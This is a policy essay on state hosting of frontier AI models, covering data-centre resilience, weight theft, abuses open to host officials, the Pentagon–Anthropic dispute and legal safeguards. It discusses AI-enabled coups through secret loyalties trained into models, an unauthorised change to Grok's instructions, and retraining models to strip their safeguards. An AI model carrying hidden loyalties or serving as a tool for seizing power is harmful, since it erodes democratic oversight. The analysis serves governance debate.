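Ukraine moved state data to private hosts to protect it from Russia. Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required much government data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament relaxed the law about a week before the Russian invasion, and ministries then copied registers and other records to Amazon and Microsoft data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon said it had helped move about ten petabytes by the summer, some of it on suitcase-sized storage devices. Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile attack had hit a government data centre.

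The case supports keeping copies where one attacker can't reach them all. A state host could also do that if a friendly country gave it space, but not under a mandate that required state-owned machines on national territory. The move made Ukraine dependent on two American companies, which initially provided much of the service free. Europe's sovereignty rules are meant to avoid this kind of dependence. The move also did not protect everything. In December 2024 attackers broke into the justice ministry's registers, which record things like property and marriages, and officials needed weeks to restore them all.

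### Private hosts fail too

Several large private hosts failed in late 2025. The table lists their approximate recovery times alongside those of the state cases and the Pangyo fire.

| Event | Host | Cause | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangyo, October 2022 | Private | Battery fire | About 5 days for KakaoTalk and related services |
| Surabaya, June 2024 | State-owned | Ransomware | 50 days for 90% of services |
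| Daejeon, September 2025 | State | Battery fire | 95 days |
| Amazon's cloud, 20 October 2025 | Private | Fault in software that manages network addresses | 15 hours |
| Microsoft's cloud, 29 October 2025 | Private | Faulty configuration change | 8 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Private | Oversized configuration file | 6 hours |
| CME, a Chicago exchange, 28 November 2025 | Private | Cooling failure | More than 10 hours |

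The gap in the table between hours for private hosts and months for states partly reflects the type of failure. Most of the private failures were software faults, which engineers can reverse, and involved no fire. The fairest comparison is between the two battery fires, which happened in the same country three years apart. Kakao recovered about nineteen times as fast as NIRS, but it is a rich company whose business depends on staying online, while NIRS was running hundreds of separate systems, many of them old, for dozens of agencies. The comparison favours private hosting, but it covers only one pair of incidents.

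Private hosts have also made the mistakes that the Korean auditors criticised. When a data centre run by the French company OVHcloud burned in Strasbourg in March 2021, some customers lost their backups because the company had stored them in the same building. During a cooling fault in 2025, CME did not switch to its backup site because early information suggested that the fault would be short.

Private data centres can also become military targets. In March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain. Amazon designs its regions so that customers' services can keep running if one group of buildings is lost, but the attack disabled more than one group. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. A state host with sites in only one country could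 not have offered that option, and a building known to serve all of a country's AI would be a more obvious target than one of many commercial sites.

### Why case reports do not give failure rates

These cases show how a state host can fail, but not how often it does. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of sites and how long each has been running, and nobody seems to publish those figures for state data centres. Newspapers report a fire at one site but not the hundreds of sites that ran without incident that year. Public and private failures are also reported unevenly. Korean auditors published a detailed examination of Daejeon, whereas a private company can settle with its customers and disclose very little, although the largest cloud companies usually publish an explanation of a big outage.

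Disasters are so rare that estimating their risk would take a long time, even with good records. If a group of sites has had no disaster in n years of combined operation, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk per site is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that a site burns down less than once a century would therefore take about 300 site-years without a fire, or 100 years for a country with three state sites.

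Researchers could learn more from ordinary outages, which are frequent, by comparing how many hours a year similar services are unavailable on state and private machines. Any difference might still be due more to funding than to ownership. Both the Korean and the Indonesian systems lacked backups largely because agencies did not pay for them, and a well-funded AI host might do better. But a finance ministry under pressure will find spare machines easier to cut than working ones. The Gongju centre took more than fifteen years to build, under governments of both main parties.

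### Two sites and a shared cause

The obvious answer to the risk of fire is a second site. Suppose that each of two sites is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and that their failures have nothing to do with each other. Both are then down together for

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 per cent of the time, which is 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each site's downtime comes from a cause that hits both sites at once. The shared part alone is 0.1 per cent, and the remaining 0.9 per cent at each site overlaps only by chance:

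0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081

Both sites are therefore down together about 0.11 per cent of the time, or nine and a half hours a year. The small shared cause makes this roughly eleven times the figure from the simple calculation. Adding a third site removes only about 40 minutes of downtime, whereas reducing the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth cuts the total to less than two hours. Money for resilience is therefore better spent on making two sites different than on building a third that is the same.

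Failures at state-run data centres would tend to share causes, because the sites would have the same budget, contractors and lapses in following procedures. If they also ran the same software, a bad update could reach all of them in minutes. In November 2025, an oversized file spread this way through Cloudflare's network and made ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach, although the machines running the models were working. If a single official could stop every site, so could a mistaken, forged or corrupt order. Spreading a model across private hosts does not remove this risk, since one order in June took Fable 5 off four platforms, but private hosts have lawyers who will ask where an order came from.

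Sites that run the same model can also fail together, because they share its flaws. A trick that gets past the safeguards at one will work at the other. A second site can keep the service running after a fire at the first, but not if the model has to be withdrawn.

### Several developers' weights in one place

Copying a model to more places makes it easier to keep running but also easier to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a site could probably keep out.

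| Level | Attackers the site should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who take an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

For security level 5, Nevo and colleagues imagine an attack by roughly a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They think no developer could reach this level yet, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. This is a good argument for state involvement in protecting weights. They also recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, which a single state host would make easier.

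Whether concentration increases the risk of theft depends on how the state's security compares with that of the commercial clouds. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers and three commercial clouds hold frontier weights, and that each site has a 2 per cent chance of theft each year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. If a mandate replaced the three clouds with one state site, six sites would remain and the chance would fall to about 11 per cent. It would return to 15 per cent only if the state's site were almost three times as likely to lose weights as a cloud.

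But that calculation covers only whether a theft happens, and a thief at the state's site could take all five developers' models along with the logs of everyone who used them. Commercial clouds have some of the same weakness, because Amazon's Bedrock already holds several developers' models. A thief who wants only the most capable model would gain little from the other four. The damage would be much greater if the site also held the only copies of the safeguards and test results, because an attacker could use those to plan the misuse of every model at once. A state host would also attract rival governments hoping to steal weights and learn what officials and companies were asking.

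States have a poor record of keeping secrets. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel and background-check records on about 22 million people. Hacking tools from both the National Security Agency and the CIA later appeared in public. These tools are perhaps the closest precedent for stolen weights, since they were valuable files that some of the world's best-protected agencies were trying to keep secret. In July 2025 intruders used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to breach the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos. Nothing suggests that they came near the OpenAI model at Los Alamos, which runs on a separate classified network.

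South Korea's intelligence service said in October 2025 that hackers had been reading files in Onnara, the document system mentioned earlier, for almost three years. Seoul Shinmun's *퇴사자가 하드 뜯어가도 몰랐다… 우주·항공 기술 유출될 판* (2026) describes an audit of state research institutes, mainly in science and aerospace, which found that people had removed hard drives and taken research data out without permission. The auditors could not trace some drives that former employees had used.

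Private hosts have had comparable failures. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through a flaw in Microsoft's cloud, and a government review board judged that Microsoft could have prevented it. This record gives no reason to assume that state ownership of a data centre would make model weights more or less safe.

### Designing a host that can lose a building

An AI host's data would be easier to restore than the Daejeon centre's. A model's weights do not change while it serves users, and the developer would have another copy. The weights are also small by the standards of government data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, compared with the 858 terabytes lost with G-Drive. However, the host could not replace its chips quickly, and a state that already had too few would have none to spare. Under the low estimate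 for a national service, a full second site would require another 5,700 chips, which the state would have to buy whether or not the first site ever failed.

South Korea's plans since the fire show what a government thinks is realistic. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Shut Down NIRS Daejeon Center by 2030* (2026) reports a decision to close the site and to build recovery systems for 134 of its 693 systems in 2026. By September, the interior ministry's target was 97 major systems by 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (2026). The two lists may not match, but the later target is slower. The ministry has moved the batteries out of the computer rooms and plans to copy data to Gongju in real time. It wants to restore the most important systems within one hour of a disaster, according to 최's *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (2026).

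Other parts of the government are further behind. Twenty of the police's 25 important systems still had no separate recovery system in October 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] '국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*. Several of them had no fixed date for getting one and were waiting for funding.

The Korean plan also moves some of the risk to companies. Confidential data will stay in government centres while less sensitive data goes to private clouds. A pilot will use private clouds as the backup for three core systems, including the post office's. Indonesia's immigration service, Ukraine's registers and Korea's disease reporting also fell back on private companies.

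A strict hosting mandate would remove that fallback. If the law allowed only state machines to serve frontier models, private companies would have no legal reason to keep chips and software ready for them, so nobody would be prepared to take over if a minister suspended the law right after a fire. The law could instead fund one or two certified private hosts to keep an encrypted copy of each model and enough capacity for hospitals and emergency services. A separate body would hold the keys and release them only when the state's site failed. The hosts should run different software from the state, and everyone involved should practise the switch at least once a year.

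Such hosts would need regular inspections and would have to protect the weights as well as the state does. If they met that standard, the government would have to explain why they could not also serve the models on ordinary days.

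## Who gains power when the state is the host

Even if a state host never suffered an attack or a fire, its officials could do harm by misusing the machines. They could do this with the powers that any host has.

### Five powers of a host

| Power | Proper use | Possible abuse by officials | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading requests | Finding dangerous misuse | Looking up what a journalist or an opposition politician has asked | Almost nobody, unless outsiders can check who opened the logs |
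| Denying service | Suspending a fraudster | Cutting off a newspaper, a trade union or a developer that has annoyed a minister | The victim, at once |
| Allocating capacity | Putting hospitals first in a shortage | Slowing down critics' accounts | Hardly anyone, since heavy demand also slows a service |
| Altering instructions | Closing a safety gap | Making a model flatter the government or avoid a scandal | Users who compare answers, if the change is crude |
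| Copying weights | Keeping a backup | Retraining a private copy without its safeguards, for the police or army | Probably nobody outside the building |

A medical report like the one in the insurance clerk's request would pass through the state's machines, so an official curious about a rival's health could find it there without breaking into the insurer. Staff with similar access have misused it. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported twelve cases over about ten years in which employees deliberately misused surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners or former partners.

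In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot run by the private company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so odd, but they would have been much slower to notice a model that slightly favoured one political party. An outside checker could detect such a change by re-running a sample of answers, but only if they had the approved instructions and a complete log.

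### How a few people could use AI to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much worse abuse, using AI to seize a state. Anyone who seizes a state has always needed other people's cooperation, including soldiers who follow orders and clerks who keep the tax office running, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. An institution could use AI systems that obey its head rather than the law, someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

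State hosting would make it easier to keep the best systems for a few people, since officials could use a new model for months before opening it to the public. They could also make a model obey a minister by rewriting its instructions. Secret loyalties usually have to be trained into a model. A mandate leaves training to the developers, though a host with the weights could do some retraining.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI that can replace most of a state's staff. A government could entrench itself more slowly with far less capable AI. Even with the models people use today, a ruling party would gain an advantage if it could read the opposition's draft speeches and legal advice.

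Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a more extreme kind of centralisation, in which one project would develop artificial general intelligence for the United States and its allies. Its tentative best guess is that centralising would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. With no competitors, fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The rest of the world would get less access to advanced AI, and the project would become closely entangled with the government.

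A hosting mandate would do only some of this. Rival developers would survive, and they would have the skill to notice if the state tampered with their models, provided they could still see how the models behaved. But a mandate would still cause almost all of the loss of access and the entanglement with government. Forethought also argues that safeguards in a single project would be easy to reverse. A company with competitors has to sell customers its best products to survive, while a monopoly does so only as long as policy requires it.

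Some researchers who worry about concentrated power are still open to centralisation. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project run jointly by several countries, although it lists concentration of power among its main concerns. Sharing control between countries would partly address this problem, but a national mandate would not.

### The power companies already have

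Supporters of public hosting can reply that private power over AI is already concentrated. A few cloud companies run most of the machines, a few developers decide what the leading models refuse to do, and voters chose none of them. Schneier and Sanders argue that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to protect the public from profit-driven AI companies but ended up running such companies themselves. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators", since Amazon's warning to officials helped cause the June shutdown.

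The power of private hosts is open to fair criticism, but a mandate would transfer it to an institution that already has police, prosecutors and tax inspectors. A company can close a customer's account but can't arrest the customer, who can usually go to a competitor. State hosting does have the advantage that voters can remove a government but not Amazon's board. That advantage is largest in countries with fair elections and independent courts, and disappears without them.

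### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its power as a customer against Anthropic, which had set limits on military use of its models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, had since March 2025 been using versions of Claude made for national security work. Anthropic's terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

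In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI permits kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

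Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, immediately suspended Claude on USAi, a platform that offers AI models to federal agencies. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within a week. The Pentagon's memorandum setting out its security concerns is dated 2 March, three days after the president's order.

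This episode is probably the best available evidence on how a government might use a host's power to shut off a model. Officials withdrew a model from a government platform over a contract dispute, before anyone had written a safety case. Private customers could keep using Claude because private clouds still served it. If the government had been the only legal host, the same order could have taken Claude away from the public. A government may stop buying a product for many reasons, though, and a mandate could let officials withdraw models only on specified safety grounds.

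Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused a law meant for saboteurs. The judge also found that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a separate exclusion of the company under a different law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

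Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 appeal ruling. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic could shape how Claude works, whatever its motives. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying the law covered deception and sabotage, not suppliers that state their restrictions openly. She warned that the company's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's terms and being treated as a security threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

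The Pentagon's concern had some basis. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an army faces real uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a vital product. One Pentagon official said that Anthropic had offered exceptions if officers called for permission in real time, which would be unworkable in combat. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by choosing another supplier, and the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that it was free to do so.

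### Whose limits bind

Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in its contract. According to the district court, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The military version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. A breach would have become known only if someone inside the government or a contractor had reported it.

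OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different deal. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but only through the cloud, with filters that OpenAI runs and updates. The company believes this will let it check for itself that the military stays within the company's limits. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked to the press, though he was writing about a competitor hours after losing his own government business. A filter can catch an open request to select targets, but it would have more trouble with surveillance, because sorting a list of names looks much the same whether they belong to suspects or to ordinary citizens.

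Where a model is hosted therefore matters more than how the contract is worded. Under a full mandate, the state would run the filters, and a developer's ability to enforce its limits would depend on what the law let it see. The model would keep the refusals its developer trained into it, unless the host retrained it to remove them. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to help arrange suitable access.

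Officials would still depend on the developer if the state hosted its models. The appeals judges rejected Anthropic's argument that it had no remote off switch, reasoning that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would train them. A government that took over hosting to escape a company's influence would soon have the same reason to take over training.

The Cairo Review expects the United States to reach that point gradually, through what it calls soft nationalisation, where companies stay private while the state gains more control over them. Reporting and testing come first, then conditions on release, and then secure facilities for selected models and government allocation of computing capacity. A hosting mandate would come in the last of these stages. The Cairo Review thinks that the government would probably seize companies outright only after a crisis or if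 milder controls failed, and that its growing leverage will push some users to open-weight models, especially Chinese ones.

### When the government owned the uranium

The United States once reserved a strategic technology for the state and later reversed the policy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the only legal owner of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and gave it nearly all the plants that produced the material. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), held the material, while companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran plants under contract. A joint committee of Congress supervised the agency.

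In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, but they had to lease their fuel from the government. By the early 1960s electricity companies were ordering commercial reactors and the government had large stocks of fuel. The AEC decided that it could protect the public without owning the fuel, through licences, inspections and strict accounting. Congress agreed and ended compulsory government ownership of the fuel in August 1964, though the state kept its enrichment plants for decades. In hosting terms, the government moved from state ownership to supervised private operation once a commercial industry depended on the material.

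The US Atomic Energy Commission had conflicting duties. It promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it also tested nuclear weapons. In the 1950s it assured people living downwind of the Nevada test site that they were safe. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1990 Congress apologised to the people downwind and created a compensation fund.

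The comparison with AI is weak in several respects. Inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The government had made almost all the fissile material that existed in 1946, so government ownership took little from private owners. AI companies, however, have spent enormous sums of private money on their models. The AEC could not learn about electricity users from nuclear fuel, but a government that hosts AI models could read the questions people ask them. AI chips are more like fissile material than model weights are, but private companies already own most of these chips.

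### What American law would allow

A president could not create a hosting mandate alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that a full licensing system for AI would need new legislation. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from companies and require them to fill government orders first. A 1934 communications law allows the seizure or shutdown of electronic devices, possibly including computers, in a national emergency, but Bullock and colleagues thought it unlikely to be used for AI.

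If Congress passed a mandate, the Constitution would require compensation for any private property the state took. This clearly covers data centres, but it is less clear whether it covers a copy of the weights. In 1984 the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, in a case about test data that the chemical company Monsanto had submitted to get pesticides approved. But it also held that a company that hands over secrets in return for permission to sell, knowing how the government will use them, cannot claim compensation afterwards. In 2015 the Court refused to apply this reasoning to a scheme that made farmers surrender part of their raisin crop, since selling raisins is not a special benefit granted by the state. A court would have to decide whether permission to sell a frontier model is such a benefit.

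A developer that lost only the right to serve its model would have a weaker claim to compensation. It could still train on its chips or rent them out, and courts rarely order compensation for a rule that leaves property with valuable uses.

Postal law is the best guide to how protections for free speech and against searches would apply to a state-run service. In 1878 the Supreme Court required a warrant to open sealed letters, even though the government carried them. In 1965 it struck down a law that held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. By analogy, a state host could not read requests without a warrant or make people apply for unpopular answers. But courts have not decided whether a model's answers count as speech, or whose speech they would be. If courts treated answers from a state machine as the government's own speech, officials would have much more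 freedom to shape them. The state could also make users consent to monitoring to use the service. A mandate should therefore explicitly give requests the same protection as sealed letters, rather than leave the question to the courts.

Legal limits are weakest when officials cite urgency. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the military's need for AI during an active conflict.

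### Objections to public ownership, and the replies

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to any government stake in AI companies. It expects officials to favour certain companies, firms to focus on pleasing politicians, and the country to lose its technological lead. It cites Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the federal agency that controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn found the agency so protective of the airlines that he helped abolish it. A newer example is the government's special share in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open.

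The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night comedians' jokes about the president, and R Street expects similar pressure on AI companies once the government has a stake in them. If the state hosted the models, officials would not need to make threats. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that a government model would reflect the views of whoever held office and would be obsolete before it was finished.

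Advocates of public ownership answer some of these objections. Schneier and Sanders point to the national research institutions behind American achievements in spaceflight and nuclear power, and to the roughly $200 billion of research funding that Congress oversees. They think cooperation would save the money companies now spend on rival training runs, and that models would be more open under democratic oversight than under shareholder control. The objection that the state can't innovate is also weaker against a hosting mandate than against public ownership, because private developers would still make the models.

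Their answer on political pressure is much weaker. They trust Congress to supervise the public laboratories, but a president's party often controls Congress. The journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a "public option", a government AI service that competes with private ones, handles the objection better because people who distrusted the government service could use a private one. A mandate would forbid that.

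### Safeguards

**Separating the operator from the regulator.** If one agency runs the machines and another inspects them, the inspectors have less reason to hide the operator's mistakes. The AEC's history strongly supports separating them. Separation also lets the operator refuse an improper request for logs by citing its own rules. But both agencies would usually answer to the same president or prime minister, and one agency can still shut another out, as South Korea's fire inspectors found. Legal independence may not last either. In 2025 the US Supreme Court let President Trump keep dismissed members of several independent commissions out of office while their lawsuits continued.

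**Several key holders.** A cryptographic key can exist in five parts, any three of which are enough to use it. A legislature, a court, the developer, the regulator and the operator could each hold one, and the machines would copy weights or change instructions only when three agreed. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an improper request, independently of the others. The chance that at least three give in is

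10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single holder. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one politician controls all five, the figure rises to nearly 6 per cent. Who appoints the holders therefore matters more than how many there are. Split keys also do nothing about slow service or a simple power cut, and a state with physical access to the chips might get round them.

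Requiring a court order to open the logs of people's requests stops officials from browsing them out of curiosity or spite, as long as the machines enforce the rule. If the operator can open the logs without the court, the rule depends on the operator's honesty. Courts can also approve orders that are far too broad. In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order that required Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls every day. A good law would require each order to name a person or an account, and would require the host to delete most logs within weeks so that fewer records could be misused.

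**Legislative audit.** Auditors who report to parliament can find patterns that no single victim would see, such as slower service for one party's supporters. South Korea's auditors uncovered much about the Daejeon fire, but only a year after it happened. Audits deter abuse more than they stop it, and officials can withhold the files. In 2002 the US Congress's audit office sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy task force, but a judge dismissed the case. An audit of AI logs would also need opposition members on the supervising committee, with clearance to read secret findings.

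**A right to appeal or to move.** An appeal helps a user or developer who knows the state has cut them off, but not someone whose requests officials are secretly reading. It also has to be fast. Anthropic waited six months for its first final ruling, then lost in another court a month later. It could survive that long because it had good lawyers and private customers on other machines. A small developer with only one legal host might go bankrupt first. The suggested short emergency pause, which lapses unless the government justifies it in court, would give such a developer a quick hearing.

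The right to move to another host is the only safeguard here that does not depend on one part of the state restraining another. It would also limit hidden abuses, because users who suspected officials of reading their requests could leave without proving it. A strict mandate rules out this right. A looser one could let users move to a certified private host that met the same safety rules, but most of the machines might then end up in private hands again.
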